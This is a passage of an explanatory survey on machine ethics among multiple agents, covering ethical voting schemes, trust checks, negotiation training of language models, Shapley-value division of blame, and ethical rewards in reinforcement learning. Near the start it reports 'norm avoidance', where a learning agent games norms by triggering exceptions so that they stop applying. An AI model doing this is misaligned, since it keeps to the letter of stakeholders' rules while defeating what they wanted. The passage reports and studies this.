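The University of Luxembourg mentions a successor to Jiminy called Dialogue Jiminy. A doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), combines an adjusted Jiminy with a program that learns from rewards. Alcaraz changed the design because of several weaknesses in Jiminy. Building the arguments takes a lot of computing. Jiminy chooses acts without allowing for uncertain results, which can make it short-sighted. It also stores stakeholders' views, which may be sensitive, and people may prefer not to disclose their real arguments.

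Alcaraz tested the combined system on a simulated taxi. Learning handles uncertainty better, but Alcaraz also identified a problem with it called norm avoidance, in which a learning agent games the norms, for example by bringing about an exception that stops a norm from applying. A smart home built this way could obey every norm its stakeholders agreed on and still behave in a way none of them wanted.

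### Letting ethical theories vote

Some disagreements are about whole ethical theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives each theory a credence, a number for how strongly the designer believes it. The credences add up to 1. The designer can also take them from a survey of stakeholders, in which case they measure disagreement between people.

Utilitarianism counts harms, while deontological theories judge acts by rules or duties, and there may be no fact about how many harms equal one broken rule. If all theories scored acts on one scale, a program could multiply each score by the theory's credence and add the results. Because they may not share a scale, Ecoffet and Lehman aimed to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the size of its scores.

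They tested two voting methods on simple grid versions of the trolley problem. In one version, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. The deontological theory counts only harms the agent causes, and it treats pushing as the worst option. The table uses their scores for a group of ten. Its votes are calculated using the second method, as if this were the agent's only decision.

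| Act | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Average vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

In Nash voting, named after the Nash equilibrium, a separate learning program represents each theory. Each program has the same budget of votes, which it can cast for or against any act. The agent weights each program's votes by the credence it gives that program's theory, then performs the act with the highest total. Each program learns to use its budget to get the best results for its own theory, given how the others vote.

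This strategic voting ruled out compromise. The agent took the act ranked first by the theory with the higher credence, however small that theory's lead. It therefore pushed or did nothing and almost never switched, although both theories rank switching second. In a simpler trolley problem, the number of people at risk did not affect the decision, because each program used all its votes whatever the stakes. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row, the programs learned to save some votes for a second case that might matter more. They also compromised occasionally after training against opponents whose theory they did not know.

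Variance voting prevents strategic voting by calculating votes from the scores. It subtracts the theory's average score from each score, then divides the result by the theory's standard deviation, which measures how spread out its scores are. Switching has the highest average vote in the table when the theories have equal credences. In the experiments, the agent averaged each theory's spread over all the situations it met, so cases with unusually high stakes got stronger votes.

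The flaw of variance voting is that adding an option every theory ranks last can change the decision. Suppose the agent can only switch the trolley towards one person, which both theories score as −1, or do nothing, with the same scores as before. For a single decision, it switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Now suppose it can also press a button that would harm a great many people, which Ecoffet and Lehman score as −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Both theories rank this last, but it increases the spread of the utilitarian scores much more. This shrinks the utilitarian votes on the other two acts, so the agent now switches only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 77%. Anyone who controls the list of options could therefore manipulate the decision.

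Nash voting did not have this problem in their tests. Ecoffet and Lehman expect every voting method to have some such flaw because of Arrow's theorem, and recommend choosing a method to suit the case. Giving theories equally strong votes is also a moral choice. It has the same weakness as rescaling everyone's welfare to run from 0 to 1, because a theory that implies little is at stake gets as much influence as one that implies a catastrophe.

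### Deciding whom to trust

All these methods can fail if agents lie about their views or circumstances. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in an approach called Caesar, which describes how each member of a group of people and machines should handle requests from the others.

Suppose someone asks a nursing robot in a care home to increase a patient's medicine. The robot first checks the request against its own ethical rules and refuses if the dose would clearly cause harm. It then checks its safety, security and privacy settings, which include who may change a dose, and estimates how far to trust the sender from the sender's role and their past dealings. The robot weighs these results before deciding, because an emergency may justify overriding a setting. For instance, a nurse may have to perform a procedure that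 normally requires a doctor if the patient would otherwise die.

Frasheri and colleagues also simulated five self-driving cars at a crossing where the traffic light turns green for any car that claims priority, as an ambulance would. They ran each of four cases 800 times. A car that falsely claimed priority arrived sooner on average and delayed the others, including a car with real priority. The simulated cars did not calculate trust, so the experiment doesn't test whether Caesar would prevent these delays.

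Caesar also leaves the original disagreement unresolved. If the care home runs short of medicine, the approach does not determine which patients should get it, and if the staff and robots fail to agree, that question remains undecided. Frasheri and colleagues leave combining conflicting ethical views to other methods and mention Jiminy as a possible component. Caesar contributes a record of each check, which investigators can later use to trace how a group reached a bad decision.

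### Training language models to negotiate

Recent work lets the agents seek agreement in ordinary language. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. They used another model to write 1,100 dilemmas, ranging from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to how to treat a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas. They also prepared 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that wants to minimise cost and one that wants to maximise quality.

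In each negotiation, the two copies took opposite personas and had up to seven turns to agree on a plan. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether they had agreed. If they had, one copy wrote up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A failed negotiation scored 0. The training ran eight negotiations on each dilemma and made the model more likely to produce the dialogue from those that scored above the average for that dilemma.

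The researchers compared the result with the original model and with a version trained alone on the same goal, without negotiation. A different model, GPT-5.2, compared pairs of answers to 100 new conflicts and 100 open-ended questions. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and discarded comparisons in which its choice depended on the order. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the model named first when the models answered with some randomness.

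| Comparison | Resolving conflicts | Collective Agency, conflicts | Collective Agency, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained vs original | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Trained alone vs original | 41.8% | 58.0% | 68.7% |
| Negotiation-trained vs trained alone | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |

The second row is perhaps the most informative. Training a model alone on a shared value made its answers fit that value better but made it worse at resolving conflicts. Anantaprayoon and colleagues found that its answers often matched the value but were impractical. Negotiation training avoided this, though it helped less with open-ended questions. During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The model's scores on general tests of reasoning and following instructions barely changed.

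The advantage over the original model is less certain than it appears in the table. Without randomness in the answers, the negotiation-trained model won 57.1% of the comparisons on resolving conflicts, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points over three runs. The researchers did not test the parts of the method separately, so the improvement might come from practising on dilemmas rather than from negotiating.

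They also relied on language models for every judgement of quality, and one of their examples gives a reason for caution about those judgements. A therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model recommends guiding the client to confess voluntarily and claims that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", although the client might refuse. The judging model criticised the original model's answer for overpromising exoneration, yet preferred the trained model's answer, which makes the same promise.

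Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that quick agreement may be a sign of "premature compromise". The scoring could encourage such compromise because it gives 0 both to an agent that rightly refuses a bad deal and to one that is merely stubborn.

### What if many agents hold a bad view?

The same worry applies to compromise in general. Suppose three of the five people who run a care home think that patients with dementia have no claim to scarce medicine. Their view would win a majority vote. It would also win under Nash voting on a single decision if the credences came from a survey of the five. A negotiated settlement might give these patients half of what they should get. In each case the bad view affects the result because enough people hold it, although its popularity is at best weak evidence that it is right.

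One reply is to set limits before any bargaining begins. In Caesar's first check, a robot refuses a request that breaks its own ethical rules, no matter how many others support it. People still have to write those rules and may disagree about them too. But people often agree on what is intolerable even when they disagree about what is best, so the limits may be easier to settle than the whole question of what is right.

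Another reply is to weigh reasons instead of counting supporters. This works well against views that rest on factual mistakes. If the three people claim that the medicine does not work for patients with dementia, an adviser like Jiminy can defeat their argument with medical evidence. If they accept the facts but value these patients less, no observation can refute them, and the result depends on who ranks the values. A designer who sets credences by the strength of each theory's case has a similar problem, because the designer may also be wrong.

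Defenders of compromise can also say that accepting a settlement does not mean endorsing the views behind it. People who must live together need decisions they can all accept. Otherwise one side imposes its view, which may be the bad one. This argument is strong when the people who lose out took part in the negotiation and can reopen it later. It is much weaker in the care home, where the patients had no vote. Counting their welfare directly would protect them better, because a loss to a patient would then count whatever the staff think of that patient's claim.

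## How can blame for a joint outcome be divided?

If the vote in that care home harms the patients, people will want to know how much each member of staff is to blame. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the difficulty of dividing a group's responsibility among its members "the problem of many hands".

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, illustrate the problem with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least 10 others will overfish, so he sees no point in holding back. They all overfish, and the fish die.

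### Why each fisherman seems almost blameless

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blame for a single agent. It depends on how much less likely the harm would have been if the agent had acted differently, and on how much more the other act would have cost in effort, time, distress or danger:

blame = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

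Here δ is how much the alternative would have lowered the probability of the harm, or zero if it would not have lowered it. The extra cost is zero if the alternative was no more costly. N is a number larger than the cost of any act. The larger N is, the less an agent can use cost as an excuse. The agent's overall blame is the highest figure that any alternative gives.

In one example, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth person's probability of dying falls to 0.2. An agent who does nothing bears no blame for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, blame of 0.8 for the sixth. In another example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Here δ is 1, but the sacrifice required can bring Bob's blame close to 0.

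A fisherman who holds back saves the fish only if exactly 9 others overfish. Suppose he thinks that each of the other 99 will independently overfish with probability 0.2. He is then more than 99% sure that at least 10 of them will overfish, and he puts the probability of exactly 9 at about 0.0017, so his blame cannot exceed that number. If all 100 fishermen think alike, their blame adds up to no more than 0.17, even though together they could have avoided the disaster.

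Replacing the agent's beliefs with more reasonable ones can sometimes correct such a result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend this for a drunk driver who thinks it is safe to drive, and for a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings about a medicine. But it doesn't help with the fishermen, because their beliefs about each other were correct. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this difficulty in their own version of the example. They suggested treating the fishermen as one agent, whose blame would be close to 1, but left open how to divide that blame among the members.

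### Blaming the group

Friedenberg and Halpern took up both parts of this suggestion. They define group blameworthiness as how far a group could have made a bad outcome less likely, at a reasonable cost, by coordinating:

group blame = highest value of δ × (N − extra cost of coordinating) / N

Now δ compares the probability of the harm as things stood with its probability after some attempt to coordinate. The cost includes the attempt itself, such as lobbying for a legal catch limit, and whatever the members do as a result. It matters whether the fishermen could have lobbied and at what cost, not whether they wanted to.

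For example, suppose sensors on the boats would have cut the probability of losing the fish from 0.99 to 0.19, at an extra cost of 200. If N is 1,000 and no other plan scores higher, the group's blame is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If no two fishermen spoke the same language and coordinating would have cost 950, the group's blame would be 0.04.

Friedenberg and Halpern assign a cost directly to each result that coordination might produce, because fully modeling the meetings, laws and threats through which a group might coordinate could be impossibly complicated. Assigning costs this way makes the definition usable, but someone still has to estimate how hard it would have been for the fishermen to agree.

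Subgroups can have different degrees of blame. A few fishermen might be powerful enough to impose fines on the rest, while most small groups could do nothing. A larger group never has less blame than a smaller group within it, because the smaller group could carry out the same plan as part of the larger one.

### Sharing the blame among members

Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms for dividing the blame:

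- Efficiency: the members' shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the agents does not change their shares, so agents in identical positions get equal shares.
- Strong monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another, the agent's share is at least as large in that situation.

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only one rule satisfies all three, the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley had introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the benefits of cooperation. Imagine that the members join the group one at a time, and that each newcomer adds something to the group's blame. A member's share is the average of what that member adds over all the orders in which the group could form:

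share of j = sum, over every group S that contains j, of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [blame of S − blame of S without j]

There are n members, s of whom are in S. The factor with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which j joins immediately after the other members of S.

Suppose three guards sleep through a burglary that any two of them could have prevented without any sacrifice. A group of one guard has blame 0, and a group of two or three has blame 1. If the guards join a group one at a time, the second raises its blame from 0 to 1 and the other two add nothing. Each guard comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets one third of the blame.

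The shares are unequal if the guards' powers differ. If guard A has the only key to the alarm, a pair without A could not have done anything. A then gets two thirds of the blame, and the other two get one sixth each.

Blaming each agent for the difference it made can assign more blame than there was loss. On the delivery street, resident C gets 5 if neither robot goes fast, 3 if one does, and 0 if both do. When both go fast, each robot makes a difference of 3, so this method blames them for 6 in total, although C lost only 5. The Shapley value instead averages the difference each robot makes over every order in which they could speed up. The first robot to speed up reduces what C gets by 2, and the second reduces it by another 3. Each robot comes first in half the orders, so each gets 2.5 of the blame.

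If the 100 fishermen are all alike, each gets one hundredth of the group's blame. In the sensor example, each share is only 0.0064, but the shares now add up to the full 0.64.

### A committee that fails to pass a bill

Friedenberg and Halpern apply their definition to a committee of seven, where a bill needs four votes to pass. All seven members agree it would be better for the bill to pass, but a member may benefit from voting no, for example by pleasing constituents, as long as the bill passes anyway. Five members vote no, and the bill fails.

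Under this approach, each member's blame depends on her own beliefs. The three members in the table below all believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. They also believed that a group of n members could apply social pressure at a cost of 100 each, raising everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points.

| Member | Blame of whole committee | Her share |
|---|---|---|
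| Voted no, switching would cost 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Voted no, switching would cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

If one voter is certain to vote no and the other six each have a 60% chance of voting yes, the bill fails with a probability of about 0.456. If all seven apply pressure, the six voters' chances of voting yes rise to 95% and the probability of failure drops to about 0.002, so the reduction, δ, is about 0.453. The pressure costs 700. The published figures fit an N of 5,000, which gives 0.453 × (5,000 − 700) / 5,000 = 0.390.

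This plan does not require the no-voter to change her own vote, because the bill is almost certain to pass without it. The committee's blame is therefore the same whether switching would cost her 2,000 or 500. But in a smaller group, which can apply less pressure, her vote is more important. With N at 5,000, she adds these amounts to a group's blame by joining it:

| Members already in the group | Switching costs 2,000 | Switching costs 500 |
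|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.196 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Average (her share) | 0.073 | 0.120 |

Her share is the average of the column because she is equally likely to join at any point. The easier it was for her to switch her vote, the more blameworthy she is, because she had less excuse for voting no.

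If she votes yes, the bill needs only three of the other six votes, and the probability of failure falls to about 0.179. Applying pressure could then have achieved less, so the committee's blame falls to 0.157. Since she already voted yes, she could only have applied pressure, like everyone else, so she gets one seventh of the committee's blame, or about 0.022. She gets some blame even though she supported the bill, because she did nothing to persuade the others.

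### Does blame always divide?

Under the efficiency axiom, a group's blame can be divided among its members with nothing left over. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that this is not always possible. A stew gets its flavour from how its ingredients combine, and nobody can say how much of the flavour comes from any one of them. Cooper thought that a group may similarly be to blame even though no particular share of the blame belongs to any member. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that he would probably reject efficiency in such cases.

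The guards' shares support Cooper to some extent. No guard caused a separate third of the burglary. Each share is one third because the method treats the guards alike and requires the shares to add up to 1. The Shapley value averages many tests of what changes when one member is left out, and a defender could argue that it therefore measures what each member contributed. But the average depends on the other members as much as on the one left out. It seems safer to treat the shares as a fair way to divide a burden, such as a repair bill that someone has to pay even if Cooper is right, than as a measurement of each member's guilt.

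Courts sometimes apply joint and several liability instead, which lets an injured party recover the full damages from any one wrongdoer. If the guards owe £90,000, the owner can collect all of it from one guard, who must then try to recover £30,000 from each of the others. If the others have no money, that guard bears the whole loss.

Friedenberg and Halpern find it more reasonable to think that legal penalties reflect other considerations as well as blame than to conclude that the law considers each guard fully to blame. They also think shares of blame still matter when the guard who paid makes a claim against the others. They cite Ferey and Dehez (2016), who found that the Shapley value fits some earlier court decisions in cases where the damage each party causes depends on what others did before. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) also arrives at the Shapley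 value, by giving more weight to agents on many of the paths a shock could take through a network.

### Whose beliefs and whose costs?

Three other committee members also voted no, and switching would have cost each of them 2,000. Each member's beliefs differed from the first no-voter's in one respect.

| What she believed | Blame of whole committee | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from n members adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
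| Pressure costs 150 per member | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| Others had only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |

These members all did the same thing, but the last one's share of the blame is almost twice that of the member who thought pressure was expensive. The member who thought pressure was weak gets a larger share than the first no-voter (0.079 against 0.073), although the committee as a whole gets less blame. Her share is larger because her own vote matters more if pressure achieves little.

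Judging each member by her own beliefs also undermines efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up to the group's blame. The six shares in the two sets of examples total 0.487, even without the seventh member's, while the whole committee's blame is only 0.390 under the first no-voter's beliefs. The shares are certain to add up to the group's blame only if the same beliefs and costs apply to everyone.

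A common standard, such as what a reasonable person would have believed, would solve this problem and stop members from escaping blame by being conveniently pessimistic about what they could achieve. But whoever sets the standard then strongly influences the verdict. In the example with the sensors, lowering N from 1,000 to 250 cuts the fishermen's blame from 0.64 to 0.16. Friedenberg and Halpern leave the choice open and ask only that people who apply the definition state whose beliefs and costs they use.

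### Who could have prevented the harm?

Some researchers use a yes-or-no test instead of degrees of blame. They start from the principle, discussed by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in 1969, that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Under their test, an agent is responsible for a harm if it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did.

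*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) adds that the agent must have known what the strategy was. In its example, a self-driving truck with failed brakes approaches a crossing. A driver on the other road could avoid a collision by speeding up or slowing down, but the right choice depends on the truck's exact speed, which she does not know. She is not to blame if she guesses wrong, but a self-driving car that received the truck's speed by radio and still made the wrong choice would be.

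*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two problems that can arise under the yes-or-no test. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several agents are responsible for the same outcome. For example, if the fish in a river die only when two factories both pollute it, either factory could have saved them, so both are responsible and each may blame the other. A responsibility gap occurs when nobody is responsible. In many American states, a prisoner facing execution gets clemency only if the clemency board and the governor both support it. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so neither is responsible.

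If coordination is free and certain to work, the Shapley value assigns each of two agents half the blame, whether each could have prevented the harm alone or they could have prevented it only together. The yes-or-no test distinguishes these cases but brings back the problem of many hands, because no individual fisherman or guard counts as responsible under it. A group can still count as responsible if we treat it as a single agent.

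Changing the order in which agents act can sometimes close a responsibility gap, though no order closes it in the clemency case. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. The rules require Ann to wear the same colour as at least one of the men, but the three choose costumes independently and turn up in red, white and blue. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses last and sees the others' choices, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first and the men see her choice, each of them can match her, so both are responsible.

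### Is it good for several agents to be responsible?

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that when two agents act in turn and know all the earlier moves, they can avoid diffusion only if one of them is a dictator, who can secure any result whatever the other does. With more agents, every possible course of events must at some point give one agent this power. A simultaneous majority vote avoids diffusion without a dictator, but it can leave a gap in responsibility. No member of the committee of seven could have guaranteed that the bill would pass, so under the yes-or-no test nobody is responsible for its failure.

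Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat shared responsibility as a goal. A procedure has peer k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for each harmful outcome. In their example, six factories take turns dumping one load of pollutant each into one of three lakes. Each factory can reach two of the lakes, and four factories can reach each lake. The fish in a lake die only if all four of those factories dump there.

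If one AI agent controls all six factories, nothing protects the fish from its mistakes. Suppose instead that one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can protect all the fish by putting one load in each lake, because the other can then add at most two loads to any lake. A disaster therefore requires both agents to fail. Mohsen and Naumov proved that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, some division among only k agents does too, and they give a fast method for finding it.

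The 2026 work thus treats as a safeguard what the 2025 work treats as a fault. Which it is in practice probably depends on whether the agents rely on each other to act. How people divide the penalty may affect this. If two agents will each pay only half the damage, each has less reason to prevent it than if it could have to pay for all of it, as under joint and several liability.

### Two cars on a snowy road

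*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) combines who could have prevented a harm with probabilities and the Shapley value. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. Even if they brake, car 1 has a 0.2 probability of failing to stop, and car 2 has a 0.6 probability. They crash if neither stops.

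Suppose neither car brakes, so a crash is certain. If both had braked, they would still have crashed with a probability of 0.12, which leaves 0.88 to divide. If only car 1 had failed to brake, the probability would have been 0.6, and if only car 2 had, it would have been 0.2. Car 1's failure therefore adds 0.48 if it is counted first and 0.8 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 0.64. Car 2's share is 0.24. Car 1 gets more because it had a better chance of preventing the crash by braking.

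Mu and Najib also let agents consider their own responsibility when they choose. A car might weigh a shorter journey against its share of responsibility for a possible crash, and Mu and Najib show how to calculate the resulting Nash equilibria. A designer who uses this method should be careful about what counts as a choice. If car 1 had tyres as bad as car 2's, its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. A manufacturer could reduce its cars' responsibility by making them less safe, unless the model also included the choice of tyres.

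### Estimating blame from data

All these calculations require probabilities and costs as inputs. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) was an early attempt to learn them from data, using Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition for single agents. Its data came from simulated decisions about lung cancer, a management game with more than 1,000 players, and a survey about trolley problems.

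Some of the results were sensible. The program assigned the decision to skip a risky test no blame for a death during diagnosis, because the test could only have made such a death more likely. In a trolley case with five people on the main track, it assigned someone who flipped an unreliable switch no blame for the five deaths if the only alternative was to do nothing. When it compared flipping the switch with every alternative, the blame rose to 0.307, because jumping in front of the trolley would have saved everyone.

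Hammond and Belle had no independent measure of correct blame, so they could check only whether certain scores were zero and others were higher, as they expected. Their program inferred people's values by assuming that people more often choose what they expect will make them better off. But in the management game, players' most common strategies had no clear link to their reported happiness.

More recent work estimates how much each language model in a team contributes. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes a method that replays a recorded conversation up to the first turn of an agent being left out. The remaining agents then continue the conversation, and a neutral or standard response replaces the omitted agent's. Comparing the results for different groups gives each agent a Shapley value, which is negative if the agent made the team's result worse. *MACIE* (2025),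 a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of groups to save computing time.

Replaying a conversation provides evidence about what would have happened without an agent, which Friedenberg and Halpern's committee members could only guess. But it measures only the agent's effect on the result, not what the agent knew or what it would have had to give up to do better. An agent that passed on a false report in good faith could get the same negative score as one that made it up.

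## Can agents learn to weigh each other's interests while all of them are learning?

A share of blame describes a choice an agent has already made, but if the agent can learn, a similar number can change its next choice. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward. Designers can include an ethical score in the reward and let the agent learn which actions score well. This is harder when several agents learn at once, because each keeps changing the conditions under which the others learn.

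### Learning among other learners

A Markov game is a repeated situation in which several learners act, each receives a reward, and their joint action changes the state of the world. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, define such a game, which they call a stochastic game, by five components:

- the possible states of the world
- the acts open to each agent
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action
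- a reward for each agent
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes later

Each agent tries to maximise the average value of its return:

return = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. The delivery street becomes a Markov game if robots A and B meet every day and their speeds affect something that carries over to the next day, such as their battery charge.

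A common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate of the return from each act in each state. After every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves an estimate. If only one program is learning and the probabilities are fixed, the estimates can settle on the right values. If B is learning too, A's estimates mix rewards earned against B's current policy with rewards earned against B's earlier policies. A may then choose the best reply to a policy B no longer follows, and B has to adjust to A's mistake.

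### How much concern is enough?

The simplest ethical reward adds a fraction of everyone else's payoff to the agent's own. On the delivery street, suppose each robot's reward is its own payoff plus a weight w times the payoffs of the other two parties. When w is 0 the robot is selfish, and when w is 1 it maximises the total. With the original payoffs, A's reward is:

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
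| A slow | 4 + 9w | 1 + 9w |
| A fast | 6 + 4w | 2 + 2w |

If B goes slow, A does better by going slow when 4 + 9w is more than 6 + 4w, which means that w is above 2/5. If B goes fast, A does better by going slow when 1 + 9w is more than 2 + 2w, which means that w is above 1/7. B's calculation is the same, so there are three cases:

- Below 1/7, Fast is still dominant. Both robots go fast, just as selfish robots do.
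- Between 1/7 and 2/5, each robot does better by doing the opposite of the other.
- Above 2/5, Slow is dominant and both robots go slow.

A little concern for others is therefore not always enough to produce cooperation. When the robots give a weight of 1/10 to each other's interests and to resident C's, the result is the same as if they gave them no weight.

With a weight of 1/4, the game has two equilibria without randomisation, one where only A goes fast and one where only B does. The total payoff in each is 10, compared with 4 for selfish robots and 13 when both go slow. One robot gets 6 and the other gets 1, although both have the same concern for others. In a third equilibrium, each robot goes fast half the time, so both go fast on a quarter of mornings and the average total is 9.25.

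Learning can also fail to reach any of these equilibria. Suppose both robots have a weight of 1/4 and each responds to what the other did the day before. If both go fast one day, both go slow the next, and they keep alternating forever, with an average total of 8.5. Real learning programs adjust more gradually and try some acts at random, which would probably break the pattern, but chance may then decide which robot yields.

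If A has a weight of 1/4 and B is selfish, B always goes fast and A's best reply is to go slow, so A loses out, as a robot that maximises the total does against a selfish partner. With a weight above 2/5, A would still lose out, but learning would be easier. Going slow would earn A more whatever B does, so changes in B's behaviour would never reverse A's ranking of the two acts.

### A reward for helping the worst off

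The weighted reward adds up other parties' payoffs. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) instead uses a term based on maximin, which counts only the worst-off agent. The simulation has four agents on a grid where berries grow. At each step an agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent, and it dies if its health runs out. In one version, each agent can pick berries only in its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others.

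An agent's well-being is how long it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries. After each act, the agent checks the lowest well-being in the group. It adds 0.4 to its reward if the act raised this minimum, and subtracts 0.4 if it passed up a chance to raise it. The researchers compared these maximin agents with ordinary learners, which lacked this term. Both kinds earned 0.5 for throwing a berry to someone else. Ordinary learners earned 1.0 for eating a berry and maximin agents earned 0.8, so that the added term did not give the maximin agents more reward to collect.

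The program also records which behaviours the agents repeat, and counts a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents share it. In one norm that emerged, a healthy agent with berries throws one to a neighbour with low well-being. The table gives average results for the allotments over 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps.

| Measure | Ordinary learners | Maximin agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 means equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
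| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

Inequality fell and the lowest well-being rose, both by large amounts. The difference in berries eaten was not statistically significant, and the difference in survival was tiny. The total also rose, although maximin can lower it, so the agents did not have to choose between raising the minimum and raising the total.

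The experiment cannot show that maximin works better than other ethical rules, because the ordinary learners had no ethical rule. A fairer comparison would have been with a term that rewards raising the total. The maximin term also ignores the size of an improvement, so an agent earns the same 0.4 for raising the minimum slightly as for saving a neighbour who is about to starve.

### Rewarding each agent for what it contributed

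When several agents share a result, a reward may not tell any of them what to change. If both delivery robots receive the total payoff as their reward, A sometimes gets 10 when it goes slow and sometimes gets 10 when it goes fast, depending on B. A difference reward reduces this confusion by subtracting what the group would have got if the agent had not acted:

difference reward = group's result − group's result without the agent's act

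If "not acting" means going slow, A's difference reward for going slow is always 0. For going fast, it is −3 when B is slow (10 − 13) and −6 when B is fast (4 − 10). A can now tell from its reward that going slow is better, whatever B does. The double counting that made such differences a poor way to divide blame doesn't matter here, because the differences don't have to add up to the total loss.

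*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) uses difference rewards in a simulated neighbourhood that shares electricity from a small hydroelectric plant. A separate program runs each household, office or school. It receives 11 measurements, such as the hour and the charge in its own battery, and sets six quantities, including how much energy to use, buy and sell.

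These quantities vary continuously, so a table with a row for every situation would need infinitely many rows. The first algorithm, QSOM, uses self-organising maps, which are sets of sample points that shift towards the data the program receives. It treats each situation as the nearest of 144 sample points and starts each act from one of nine other points, so its table needs only 1,296 estimates. The second algorithm, QDSOM, uses a map designed to readjust faster after a sudden change. Both algorithms keep trying new acts indefinitely, because people may change their minds about what counts as ethical.

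To imitate such a change, Chaput and colleagues used one reward that at first measured only how much the program contributed to over-consumption. They added equality of comfort between buildings after 2,000 steps, and the building's own comfort after 6,000. They compared their algorithms with DDPG, a well-known method that uses neural networks, and MADDPG, a version in which the learners share data during training. The table gives average scores over ten runs with a full year's pattern of energy needs. A score of 1 is close to ideal.

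| Method | 26 buildings | 100 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| QSOM | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| QDSOM | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| DDPG | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| MADDPG | 0.63 | 0.62 |

QSOM performed best with the changing reward, though it did somewhat worse with more buildings. Its lead was smaller on simpler goals. For example, when the reward counted only over-consumption, DDPG did about as well in three of the four settings. MADDPG's low scores are surprising because sharing data should help. When the reward counted only equality, a goal that never changed, MADDPG scored only 0.54 while every other method scored at least 0.99. It may have been a poor fit for this simulation.

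The researchers also compared two ways of combining conflicting goals. One reward adds 0.8 times the over-consumption score to 0.2 times the comfort score, and the other multiplies the two scores. A building that scores 0.9 for over-consumption and 0.1 for comfort gets 0.74 from the sum but 0.09 from the product. A program that learns from the sum can therefore leave the building's occupants very uncomfortable and still earn a good reward.

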